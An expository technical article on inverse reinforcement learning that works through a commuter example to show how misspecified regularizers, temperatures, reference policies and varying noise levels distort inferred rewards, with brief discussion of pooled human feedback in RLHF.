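# How a wrong regularizer, temperature or reference policy changes the rewards inferred from behavior

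## Inferring rewards from an agent assumed to be regularized

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. What the agent wants is represented as a reward, a numerical score for what happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the IRL problem in 2000. Researchers have since used IRL to study animal behavior, model drivers, and teach robots tasks whose rewards are hard to write by hand. Economists study a closely related problem under the name revealed preference.

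Behavior alone does not determine which reward an agent is pursuing. Someone who boards the slow train may like slow trains, may have misread the timetable, or may have boarded out of habit. To choose among these explanations, the learner needs a behavior model, a rule that maps each reward function to the behavior of an agent with that reward. Common behavior models are simple, and most assume that the agent pursues its reward with some noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a full account of how human preferences produce human behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They expect no behavior model to be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The gap between the assumed model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. The practical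 question is how much a given gap changes the inferred reward.

### A commute as a decision process

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

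Skalse and Abate mention a choice between two train routes, which we can turn into a small MDP with invented numbers. At home, a commuter chooses either a direct train or a route with a connection, and this choice earns no reward itself. On the direct train, the commuter sits on the left or the right, and either choice earns a reward of 9 on arrival. At the interchange, the commuter can hurry, catch the connection and arrive early, which earns 10, or dawdle and miss it, which earns 0. On both routes, the trip ends after this second choice. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

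The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. At home it is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the connection and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the direct train. An IRL learner watches this commuter over many mornings. The learner knows the network, usually takes $\gamma$ as given, and must infer the payoffs 9, 9, 10 and 0, or others that work equally well. A hat marks what the learner assumes or infers, so $\hat r$ is the inferred reward and $r$ the true one.

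### Reward minus a penalty

A large family of behavior models comes from one formula. The agent follows the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The regularizer $\Omega$ is a convex function that penalizes a policy according to how it spreads probability over the actions in a state, and the strength $\alpha$ is the weight on that penalty. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) describes the result as an ordinary MDP with an extra "regularization cost" at each stage. The usual choice is negative Shannon entropy, $\Omega = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely and so penalizes predictable behavior.

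The penalty is there partly for a technical reason. Without it, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so any record of trips is consistent with a commuter who is indifferent to everything. A strongly convex $\Omega$ prevents this because each reward then has exactly one optimal policy. Under the entropy regularizer, for example, a totally indifferent commuter would choose uniformly at random, which is refuted if the commuter hurries on 99 mornings in 100. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) builds on this uniqueness and gives a formula for recovering a reward from an observed policy for any such $\Omega$.

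The penalty can also describe the person, with $\Omega$ representing the kind of noise in their choices. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) establishes a nested relationship between regularized MDPs and MDPs with random noise, so a regularizer can often be interpreted as a distribution of random shocks to the agent's choices. Shannon entropy corresponds to shocks from the Gumbel distribution and gives every action, however bad, some probability. Tsallis entropy, a family of alternatives that Jeon and colleagues also cover, can give bad actions zero probability. With $\alpha = 2$, the commuter dawdles at the interchange on about 0.7 percent of mornings under Shannon entropy, but never under the best-known Tsallis regularizer, a penalty on squared probabilities.

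The strength $\alpha$ represents the amount of noise. The Shannon commuter misses the connection on 38 percent of mornings when $\alpha$ is raised from 2 to 20, and the mistakes disappear as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The third part is a reference policy $\mu$, which stands for habit, or whatever the person does by default. It enters through the choice of $\Omega$ as the relative entropy (also called KL divergence) between the policy and the default:

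$$\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s)) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the person follows the habit $\mu$ and grows as they depart further from it. If $\mu$ is uniform, the penalty is negative Shannon entropy plus a constant, so plain entropy is the special case of a person with no habits. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this more general objective.

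Neuroscientists have treated the default policy as a real habit. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose that the brain plans by optimizing softly around a default policy, with relative entropy as a "control cost". In their two-option example with a uniform default, maximizing reward alone would mean choosing the better option with probability 1, while the best trade-off between reward and control cost chooses it with probability 0.73. They use the same cost to explain graded failures of control, such as slips of action. Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, applied a similar model to people who had walked a fixed route through a virtual maze five times and then had to find their own way between landmarks. They set the default policy $\mu$ to the trained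 route wherever it ran and to a uniform distribution elsewhere. Such a default is the modeler's guess at the habit, and it can be crude. One participant walked the trained route in the opposite direction, and the model assigned this a high cost, although following a familiar corridor in reverse may take little mental effort.

These papers interpret the penalty differently. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the entropy bonus as a way to account for random mistakes. Piray and Daw present it mainly as the downside of an approximation that makes planning tractable. Lancia and colleagues treat it as mental effort. If the penalty represents mistakes, it is clearly not part of what the person wants, and the learner should exclude it from the inferred reward. Effort is harder to classify, since wanting to avoid it is arguably a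 preference like any other. The formula has a reward term and a penalty term, but the modeler has to decide what belongs in each.

### The three standard behavior models

According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of three behavior models. In the simplest, optimality, the agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, so a larger $\beta$ brings behavior closer to optimal. In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, the agent maximizes the regularized objective above with Shannon entropy as the regularizer. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then.

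The MCE policy has a closed form in terms of a soft action value, which solves the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

The agent then takes each action with probability $\exp\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\alpha\big)$. Gleave and Toyer observe that these are the ordinary equations for optimal values, with a log-sum-exp (a "soft" maximum) in place of the hard maximum. With a reference policy, $\mu(a|s)$ multiplies both each exponential in the sum and the final probability.

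Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies both apply a softmax to an action value. The Boltzmann-rational policy uses $Q^*$, the value of an action if the agent acts optimally from the next step on, while the MCE policy uses $Q_{\text{soft}}$, its value if the agent stays regularized, with all future penalties included. The choice at the interchange is the last one, so both models predict that the commuter dawdles there on 0.7 percent of mornings. At home, where a later choice remains, they predict different preferred routes.

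| Behavior model | Action probabilities | Takes the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | only actions with the highest $Q^*$ | always |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 0.5$ | proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$ | 61% of mornings |
| MCE, $\alpha = 2$ | proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}/\alpha)$ | 46% of mornings |

The reversal is easiest to see when the penalty is measured relative to choosing by coin toss. To catch the connection reliably, the commuter must depart far from that default at the interchange. At $\alpha = 2$ the penalty for doing so is 1.3, which reduces the route's expected 9.9 to 8.6. On the direct train the commuter can choose a seat at random, so there is no penalty and the value stays at 9. Skalse and Abate use this kind of reasoning to defend MCE as a model of bounded rationality: people with limited attention may avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. The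 Boltzmann-rational commuter is just as careless at the interchange but chooses a route as if perfect behavior were guaranteed from there on. As *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) explains, a Boltzmann-rational agent therefore always gives the best action the highest probability, while an MCE agent may not.

MCE began as a way to choose a policy from limited data, not as a theory of human error. In the original derivation by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which Gleave and Toyer retrace, the learner knows only some averages of the demonstrator's behavior, such as minutes traveled and trains changed. Many policies match those averages, so the learner picks the most random one to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. The weights that enforce the match turn out to work as a reward function. MCE can therefore be a cautious default for the learner as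 well as a claim about the demonstrator. Reading the weights as what a person wants assumes the claim about the demonstrator.

Papers use "temperature" in two opposite senses. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ the temperature, so a high temperature in their papers means nearly optimal behavior. Chen and colleagues use the term for the penalty weight $\alpha$, so a high temperature means noisy behavior. The second usage is safer and matches physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder. In that usage, $\alpha$ is the temperature and $\beta = 1/\alpha$ is the inverse temperature, or rationality coefficient.

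### What a correct model still leaves open

Even with the right behavior model, the right parameters and unlimited data, the learner can't identify a unique reward. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the discounted sum along any path, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so the agent behaves the same way with or without the shaping.

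If the interchange has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the trip from home to the interchange earns an extra 4.5. Every action at the interchange loses 5, which has a discounted value of 4.5 from home, so the two changes cancel. The commuter's behavior stays the same, although the new reward, read literally, describes someone who likes arriving at interchanges and dislikes leaving them. Gleave and Toyer prove that MCE behavior is unaffected too. Shaping lowers $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in the state, and a softmax depends only on differences between actions. Jeon and colleagues extend the result to any regularizer of the policy.

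Skalse and Abate prove that this is nearly all the ambiguity in the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models when their parameters are known. The only other ambiguity arises when rewards depend on the next state, because behavior then depends only on their average over next states. Optimal behavior reveals far less about the rewards. For example, if a commuter always takes the connection and always hurries, we learn that this plan is best but almost nothing about how bad the alternatives are.

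The reward $r$ cannot be recovered exactly, so the inferred reward $\hat r$ is judged by one of two standard definitions of "correct". The looser one requires $\hat r$ to have the same optimal policies as $r$. The stricter one requires it to order all policies from worse to better in the same way as $r$. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same ordering exactly when they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and the next-state averaging just mentioned. Doubling every payoff does not change the ordering, but at a fixed $\alpha$ it makes an MCE agent less random, so a learner who knows $\alpha$ can tell the doubled reward from the original.

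The stricter standard is useful because a reward that gets only the best plan right is a poor guide whenever that plan is unavailable. In the commute example, raising the payoff for a missed connection from 0 to 9.9 leaves the optimal plan unchanged, so the altered reward meets the looser standard. But if a broken escalator makes hurrying impossible, a commuter following the altered reward would go to the interchange and miss the connection for 9.9 instead of taking the direct train for 9. Under the true reward, the missed connection is worth 0.

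Both standards are binary, and Skalse and Abate add a graded measure, the STARC distance, which is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. Both standards also apply to only one environment. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change after learning, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies even if the behavior model is correct.

### Copying someone and learning what they value

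How much these errors matter depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses. In the first, imitation learning, the reward is only a means of reproducing the demonstrator's behavior. For example, an app that predicts which train the commuter will board can run $\hat r$ back through the behavior model used to infer it. If the resulting predictions are right, it doesn't matter that $\hat r$ represents a habit as a preference.

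The goal of preference inference is to learn the reward itself. An app that books trips for a commuter has no reason to copy the commuter's missed connections. It should plan well for the inferred reward, without the noise and habit in the commuter's behavior. But then the behavior model no longer compensates for errors in the inferred reward, and the app will pursue whatever the learner mistook for reward.

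## What the learner recovers when one assumption is wrong

A learner often cannot tell from the fit that its behavior model is wrong. Suppose the learner has watched the commuter long enough to know the policy $\pi$ exactly, and the commuter takes every action at least occasionally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any such policy and any choice of value function, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal under entropy regularization. A learner who assumes Shannon entropy will therefore always find a reward $\hat r$ that fits perfectly, even if the commuter's noise has nothing to do with Shannon entropy, and $\hat r$ will absorb the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong behavior model the inferred reward is still well defined but need not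 equal the agent's own reward.

We can find how a wrong assumption changes the inferred rewards by writing down the policy that the true process produces and then inverting it with the wrong model. The derivations and numbers below are our own unless we name a source.

### From a policy back to a reward

In each state, a regularized agent picks the action probabilities that maximize the expected action value minus $\alpha\,\Omega$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. So the action value minus $\alpha$ times the slope of $\Omega$ must be the same number for every action the agent sometimes takes. A learner who assumes $\hat\Omega$ and $\hat\alpha$ turns this condition around:

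$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\alpha\,\big[\nabla\hat\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s))\big]_a + c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is any constant for the state. For Shannon entropy the slope is $\log\pi(a|s)$ plus a constant, so the learner simply takes the logarithm of the observed probabilities.

Jeon and colleagues give a version that fixes the constant, so that the result is itself a valid reward:

$$t(s,a) = [\nabla\Omega(\pi)]_a - \sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,[\nabla\Omega(\pi)]_{a'} + \Omega(\pi(\cdot|s)),$$

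with the strength absorbed into $\Omega$. Their proof is short. If $t$ is the reward, an agent's regularized objective equals minus the discounted sum of Bregman divergences between its policy and the observed one. A Bregman divergence is a kind of distance derived from $\Omega$, and it is zero only when the two policies agree, so the observed policy is the unique optimum. In their presentation of the work, Jeon and colleagues point out that $t$ is an advantage: it measures how much better an action is than the regularized value of the state.

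Adding any function $v$ of the state gives the full family of solutions:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat\alpha\,\big[\nabla\hat\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s))\big]_a + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

The terms in $v$ are potential shaping. Jeon and colleagues left open whether the shaped versions of $t$ are the only solutions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves that they are for Shannon entropy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relation for any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer, and notes that the same observed policy yields a different reward under a different regularizer.

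So apart from shaping, the inferred reward depends on the learner's assumptions only through $\hat\alpha\nabla\hat\Omega(\pi)$.

### A wrong strength rescales the reward

Dividing the agent's objective by $\alpha$ does not change which policy maximizes it. The policy therefore depends on the reward and the strength only through the ratio $r/\alpha$. A learner with the right regularizer and the wrong strength finds a reward with $\hat r/\hat\alpha = r/\alpha$, so up to shaping

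$$\hat r = \frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\, r.$$

This holds for every regularizer. It also holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, because doubling all rewards doubles $Q^*$.

If a distracted commuter has $\alpha = 20$ and the learner assumes $\hat\alpha = 2$, the learner infers payoffs of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0 instead of the true 9, 9, 10 and 0. An app that plans for the inferred payoffs without noise still books the connection and hurries. The inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, so it also meets the stricter standard of correctness. This is the argument for calling a wrong temperature harmless.

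The same equivalence appears when people compare two options instead of demonstrating a task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people who label which of two trajectories is better, and varies the noise in their labels. Doubling the temperature makes a labeler act as though the two trajectories were half as far apart in quality. If the labeler chose the better trajectory 90 percent of the time before, they choose it 75 percent of the time after the temperature doubles.

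Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a wrong temperature as a special case of an expert who pursues a slightly different reward, provided that the rescaled reward is among those the learner considers. Suppose the learner confines payoffs to the range from 0 to 10 and assumes $\hat\alpha = 40$ for our distracted commuter. A perfect fit would need a gap of 20 between the payoffs for catching and missing the connection, but the range allows at most 10. The learner must then choose a reward that fits less well, and that reward may not be a rescaled copy of the true one.

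### When the scale matters after all

The size of $\hat r$ becomes important as soon as the learner combines it with something measured on another scale.

Suppose the payoffs are in euros and the ticket for the connection costs 50 cents more, payable at home. The connection is worth $0.9 \times (10 - 9) = 0.9$ euros more to the commuter, which is more than the surcharge. Under the shrunken reward it is worth only 9 cents more, so the app declines it.

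An app may also reuse $\hat r$ with its own regularization, at strength $\alpha_{\text{new}}$. It then behaves like an app with the true reward and a strength of $(\alpha/\hat\alpha)\,\alpha_{\text{new}}$. If $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ equals the assumed $\hat\alpha$, the two errors cancel and the app reproduces the commuter's behavior exactly, including the missed connections. This is fine if the app is meant to imitate the commuter, but bad if it is meant to assist. Villin and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned with the wrong temperature and reused at the assumed one performs, in the limit, about as well as the expert did, and that extra demonstrations cannot remove the remaining shortfall. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known temperature, as much of the literature does, and lists this as a limitation because a wrong value may affect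 both the inferred reward and performance on a later task.

A wrong temperature is most troubling when the learner adds up several people's rewards to choose for the group. Suppose two people each prefer their favorite of two options by 3, but one has $\alpha = 1$ and the other $\alpha = 3$. The first picks the favorite 95 percent of the time and the second 73 percent of the time. A learner who assumes $\hat\alpha = 1$ for both infers gaps of 3 and 1, so the noisier person's preference counts a third as much in the sum. If the two people want opposite things, the options tie under the true rewards, but the inferred sum favors the more consistent person's choice by 2.

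The error can also make the learner choose against the person who cares more. Suppose the first person prefers option X by 1 and the second prefers option Y by 2, with the same strengths as before. Y has the higher true total, but the learner infers gaps of 1 and 0.67, so it chooses X.

Assuming equal noise for everyone is standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each annotator has a separate utility for each answer, but the random shocks to those utilities have the same scale $\tau$ for all annotators. The method then fits a single reward to everyone's pooled comparisons. Pooling averages choice probabilities rather than summing rewards, but it biases the result in the same direction.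 For the two people with equal and opposite preferences of 3, X wins 95 percent of the first person's comparisons and 27 percent of the second's, an average of 61 percent. The fitted reward is therefore 0.45 higher for X than for the alternative, although the two preferences cancel.

An obvious repair is to give each person a separate strength. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does something similar, using a scale function that makes a teacher's rationality depend on contextual information about the teacher. The method must estimate the scale and the reward together. But behavior still depends only on the ratio $r/\alpha$, so $(r, \alpha)$ and $(cr, c\alpha)$ produce identical behavior for any positive $c$. Fixing the size of each person's reward therefore requires a further assumption.

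*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) gives every reward the same norm, so the temperature has to account for all differences in consistency. The method sorts unlabeled trajectories by goal and noise at the same time. In one example, two shoppers want to reach the same electronics store, but one walks straight there while the other drifts into side corridors. Many methods for inferring several rewards assume the same amount of noise for everyone and can mistake such a difference for a difference in preference. The paper also applies the method to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks. A model with four kinds of reward and three levels of temperature scored better on a standard model selection criterion than any candidate with a single temperature, so differences in noise seem to be common outside textbook examples. Birds with higher fitted temperatures tended to be farther ahead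 along the route. That would make sense if leading birds are searching for rising air, as other research suggests, in which case some of the "noise" has a purpose.

Scaling everyone's rewards to a fixed norm works well for finding people who want the same thing, but for adding up rewards it is as arbitrary as assuming equal noise. In the example where the second person cares twice as much as the first, normalized rewards produce a tie. A learner that assumes equal noise attributes every difference in consistency to how much people care, while one that fixes the norm attributes none of the difference to that. Choices alone are compatible with both assumptions, so a learner needs other evidence about how much each person cares in order to compare them.

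A wrong strength may not be harmless when the learner fits a single reward to several demonstrators, because the rescaling result covers only one demonstrator with one strength. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study a maximum-entropy learner who fixes an inverse temperature for each demonstrator in advance, based on a declared level of skill. They construct datasets in which some blend of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behavior, but every reward this learner can return rates the truly optimal policy below another policy by at least a fixed amount. They attribute this to maximum likelihood, which tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. Their framework does not require demonstrators to follow a softmax, so the failure may come as much from assuming the wrong kind of noise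 as from assuming the wrong amount.

### A wrong reference policy turns habit into preference

Now suppose the person has a default policy $\mu$. Chen and colleagues start from the form of the optimal policy in this case:

$$\pi(a|s) = \mu(a|s)\,\exp\!\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\alpha\big).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + V_{\text{soft}}(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{\text{soft}}(s')]$. The learner applies the same formula with $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\mu$. Substituting the true policy into the learner's formula leaves, up to shaping,

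$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\, r(s,a) + \hat\alpha\,\log\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\mu(a|s)}.$$

The first term is the harmless rescaling. The second term is new, and it adds reward to every action that the person takes by default more often than the learner assumes, regardless of what the person wants.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions with true rewards 0 and 1, and has a habit of taking the first, represented by the reference policy $\mu = (0.9, 0.1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the person takes the worse action 77 percent of the time. A learner who assumes the correct $\alpha$ but a uniform reference policy $\hat\mu$ infers a reward gap of $\log 9 - 1$, or about 1.2, in favor of the worse action. The inferred reward fails even the looser standard because it makes the worse action optimal.

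The inferred preference reverses whenever $\alpha\log 9$ exceeds the true gap. Changing the assumed strength $\hat\alpha$ cannot correct this, because it multiplies both terms of the formula equally. When the person's own $\alpha$ is below about 0.46, they overcome the habit often enough for the learner to get the order right, though the inferred gap is still too small.

The opposite mistake, assuming a habit that the person doesn't have, is just as damaging. Take a person with no habit who prefers the first action by 1 and so chooses it 73 percent of the time. A learner who assumes a default of (0.9, 0.1) expects someone indifferent to choose the first action 90 percent of the time. Because this person chooses it less often than that, the learner infers a preference of 1.2 for the second action. A related error could arise in the study by Lancia and colleagues, where one participant walked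 the trained route backward. Their default policy gave that direction little probability, so a learner using it would credit the participant with a strong liking for the reversed route.

In a longer task, the learner assigns the spurious reward to the habitual action itself, wherever it occurs. Suppose the commuter has $\alpha = 0.5$ and a habit of boarding the direct train on 90 percent of mornings, with no habits later in the trip. The habit reduces the share of mornings on which this commuter takes the connection from 76 percent to 26 percent. A learner who knows $\alpha$ but assumes no habits infers the correct payoffs on arrival, plus a bonus of 0.29 for boarding the direct train and a penalty of 0.80 for boarding the other one. Under these inferred rewards, the best plan is the direct train, worth 8.39, rather than the connection, worth 8.20. The app therefore books the direct train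 every day, although the commuter would be better off with the connection.

Assuming the wrong reference policy causes large errors when an option's true default probability $\mu$ is very small. Suppose a person likes two options equally but has barely heard of one, so its default probability is 0.001. A learner who assumes the two options have equal default probabilities mistakes this unfamiliarity for a dislike of about 6.9 at $\hat\alpha = 1$. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the inferred reward is minus infinity.

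Learners often choose $\hat\mu$ for convenience. Chen and colleagues, whose method needs the gradient of $\log\hat\mu$, suggest a simple distribution such as a uniform or a Gaussian. Suppose the action $a$ is how hard a driver turns the steering wheel, and the driver's real default is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ centered on straight ahead. The formula implies that a learner with a uniform $\hat\mu$ infers an extra reward of $-\hat\alpha a^2/2\sigma^2$, a dislike of sharp turns that the driver does not have. If the learner assumes the Gaussian and the driver has no default, the sign changes and the learner infers that the driver likes sharp turns.

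*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows this result for language models in the forward direction, from reward to behavior. When a system maximizes reward while staying close to a reference model $p$, adding a multiple of $\log p$ to the reward has exactly the same effect as raising the reference model to a power. An observer who assumes the reference model is $p$ when it is actually $p^2$ will therefore infer an additional reward of $\log p$ for producing likely text. The observer can't tell which description is right from one policy in one environment, because a change in the reward can offset any change in the reference model.

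### A wrong regularizer distorts the spacing between actions

If the learner assumes a regularizer with the wrong shape, it applies the wrong function to the observed probabilities. Shannon entropy calls for a logarithm, while the quadratic Tsallis regularizer, $\Omega = \frac12\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2$, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The policy for the quadratic regularizer, called sparsemax, divides the action values by $\alpha$, subtracts a common threshold, and sets any negative results to zero.

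Jeon and colleagues used a four-armed bandit as a test, which is a one-step choice among four actions that the expert takes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A learner that assumes a quadratic regularizer infers rewards that rise in three equal steps from the least likely action to the most likely. A learner that assumes Shannon entropy with $\hat\alpha = 1$ infers steps of 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, so it rates the worst action much lower than the others.

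The uneven spacing can reverse a ranking. Take a quadratic agent with $\alpha = 1$ and three actions.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of the action | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value inferred by a Shannon learner, $\hat\alpha = 1$ | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |

The order of the three actions is preserved, because both functions increase with probability. The order of policies can still change. Under the true reward, a policy that flips a coin between the best and worst actions earns 0.25 on average, more than the 0.2 from always taking the middle action. Under the Shannon learner's inferred reward, the coin flip earns 0.90 and the middle action 1.10. So $\hat r$ has the same optimal policy as the true reward but ranks other policies differently.

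No value of $\hat\alpha$ corrects this, because changing $\hat\alpha$ scales all the gaps equally and leaves the middle action 61 percent of the way from worst to best, when the true figure is 40 percent. This is the main difference from a wrong strength, which the learner could correct by multiplying the reward by one number.

The distortion reverses when the agent is Shannon and the learner is quadratic. A Shannon agent with values 2, 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$ acts with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A quadratic learner with $\hat\alpha = 1$ infers gaps of 0.42 and 0.15, although both true gaps are 1, so it especially underestimates the difference between the mediocre action and the bad one. This learner can also never infer a gap larger than $\hat\alpha$ between actions that the agent sometimes takes, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1.

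A learner that assumes the wrong regularizer still identifies the best action in a single choice, but over several steps it can get the best plan wrong. Suppose the commuter's reward is now 8.7 for catching the connection and 0.7 for missing it, and still 9 for either seat on the direct train, so that the direct train is the better plan. A quadratic commuter with $\alpha = 10$ chooses the connecting route on 38 percent of mornings and misses the connection on 10 percent of those. A Shannon learner with $\hat\alpha = 1$, which fixes the reward for the seats at 9 and for the choice at home at zero, infers a reward of 9.04 for catching the connection and would therefore recommend that route. The reversal is small, and we chose the numbers to produce it. It happens because the learner misjudges how hard the commuter finds it to be careful at the interchange and compensates by changing the inferred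 reward there.

The error is largest when the agent gives some actions zero probability. If the quadratic agent from the table instead has values of 1.5, 0.2 and 0, it always takes the best action, because that action is more than 1 ahead of the others. The Shannon learner takes the logarithm of zero and infers a reward of minus infinity for the other two. If the learner adds one imaginary observation of each action, a common precaution with finite data, it infers that the best action is ahead of each of the others by 6.9 after a thousand choices and by 13.8 after a million. The true gaps are 1.3 and 1.5, so the error grows with more data.

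A learner with the correct quadratic model does better but still cannot recover the gaps. An action that the agent never takes could be 1 worse than the best or 100 worse, and the agent would behave the same way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that identifying a reward up to potential shaping depends on entropy regularization, which gives every action a positive probability. Jeon and colleagues ran into a practical form of the problem when they gave two of the four bandit actions zero probability. With an unrestricted neural network as the reward model, their algorithm failed to recover the rewards of those two actions because it had too few samples of them. A network structured around a probability distribution did recover them. But "recover" here means matching the value of $t$ from the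 formula, and any lower value for those two actions would explain the expert's behavior just as well.

Some kinds of noise lie outside the whole family, such as that of an epsilon-greedy agent, which takes the best action except for a fixed fraction of the time, when it picks at random. Rolland and colleagues note that their results do not cover such agents, since their behavior reveals which action is best but not the relative differences between actions. A Shannon learner infers differences anyway. With three actions and a random choice 10 percent of the time, the agent takes the best action 93 percent of the time, and the learner infers at $\hat\alpha = 1$ that it is better than each of the others by 3.3. That number reflects only the rate of random choices and would be the same however large or small the true differences were.

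Rolland and colleagues consider it an open question whether choosing another regularizer helps to capture how real people behave. The examples above suggest that the answer matters when a learner has to weigh gambles or plan several steps ahead. A learner that only needs the best action in a one-step choice can get the regularizer's shape quite wrong and still find it.

### A strength that changes from one situation to another

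So far we have assumed that the person's regularization strength is the same in every situation. But people are more careful in some situations than others, depending on how tired or hurried they are, or how hard the options are to compare. A learner that assumes a single $\hat\alpha$ then scales the inferred rewards by a different factor in each situation, even if its regularizer has the right shape.

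A person faces two separate choices. In the first, the right action is better by 1 and the person has $\alpha = 1$. In the second, it is better by 2 and the person, by now tired, has $\alpha = 4$. With $\hat\alpha = 1$, the learner infers gaps of 1 and 0.5. It therefore treats a mistake in the second choice as half as bad as one in the first, when it is actually twice as bad. An assistant that uses these estimates and can prevent only one of the mistakes will prevent the less serious one. The learner still identifies the best action in each choice, so checking only the recommended actions would not reveal the error.

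When one choice leads to another, even the best plan can change. If the strength is $\alpha(s)$ in state $s$, the same substitution as before gives, up to shaping,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha(s)}\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s)\Big),$$

where $V$ is the agent's regularized value. With a constant strength, the terms in $V$ are ordinary shaping and drop out. With a varying strength, each state multiplies them by a different factor, so they no longer cancel and part of the person's expectations about the future ends up in the reward.

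Suppose that in the original commute the commuter has $\alpha = 1$ at home and on the direct train but $\alpha = 4$ in the crowded interchange, with the penalty measured relative to a coin toss. The commuter plans around this weakness, as an MCE agent does, and takes the connection on only 21 percent of mornings. The learner assumes $\hat\alpha = 1$ throughout, so it infers from the commuter's errors at the interchange that missing the connection doesn't matter very much, and from the commuter's reluctance to go there that even catching it isn't very attractive. With the rewards for the seats fixed at 9 and for the choice at home at zero, the learner infers 8.16 for catching the connection and 5.66 for missing it, where the true payoffs are 10 and 0.

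An app with this reward books the direct train. Under the true payoffs, the connection is better for anyone who would reliably catch it, and the app could have reminded the commuter to hurry. The learner inferred that the commuter disliked the connection, when in fact the commuter avoided it because they realistically expected their attention to lapse.

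## Which behavior models tolerate which mistakes

Given the model of behavior a learner assumes, we can try to list all the true processes that would still leave the inferred reward correct. Skalse and Abate worked out these lists for the three standard models in their 2023 paper, and sharpened several of the results in a longer paper a year later.

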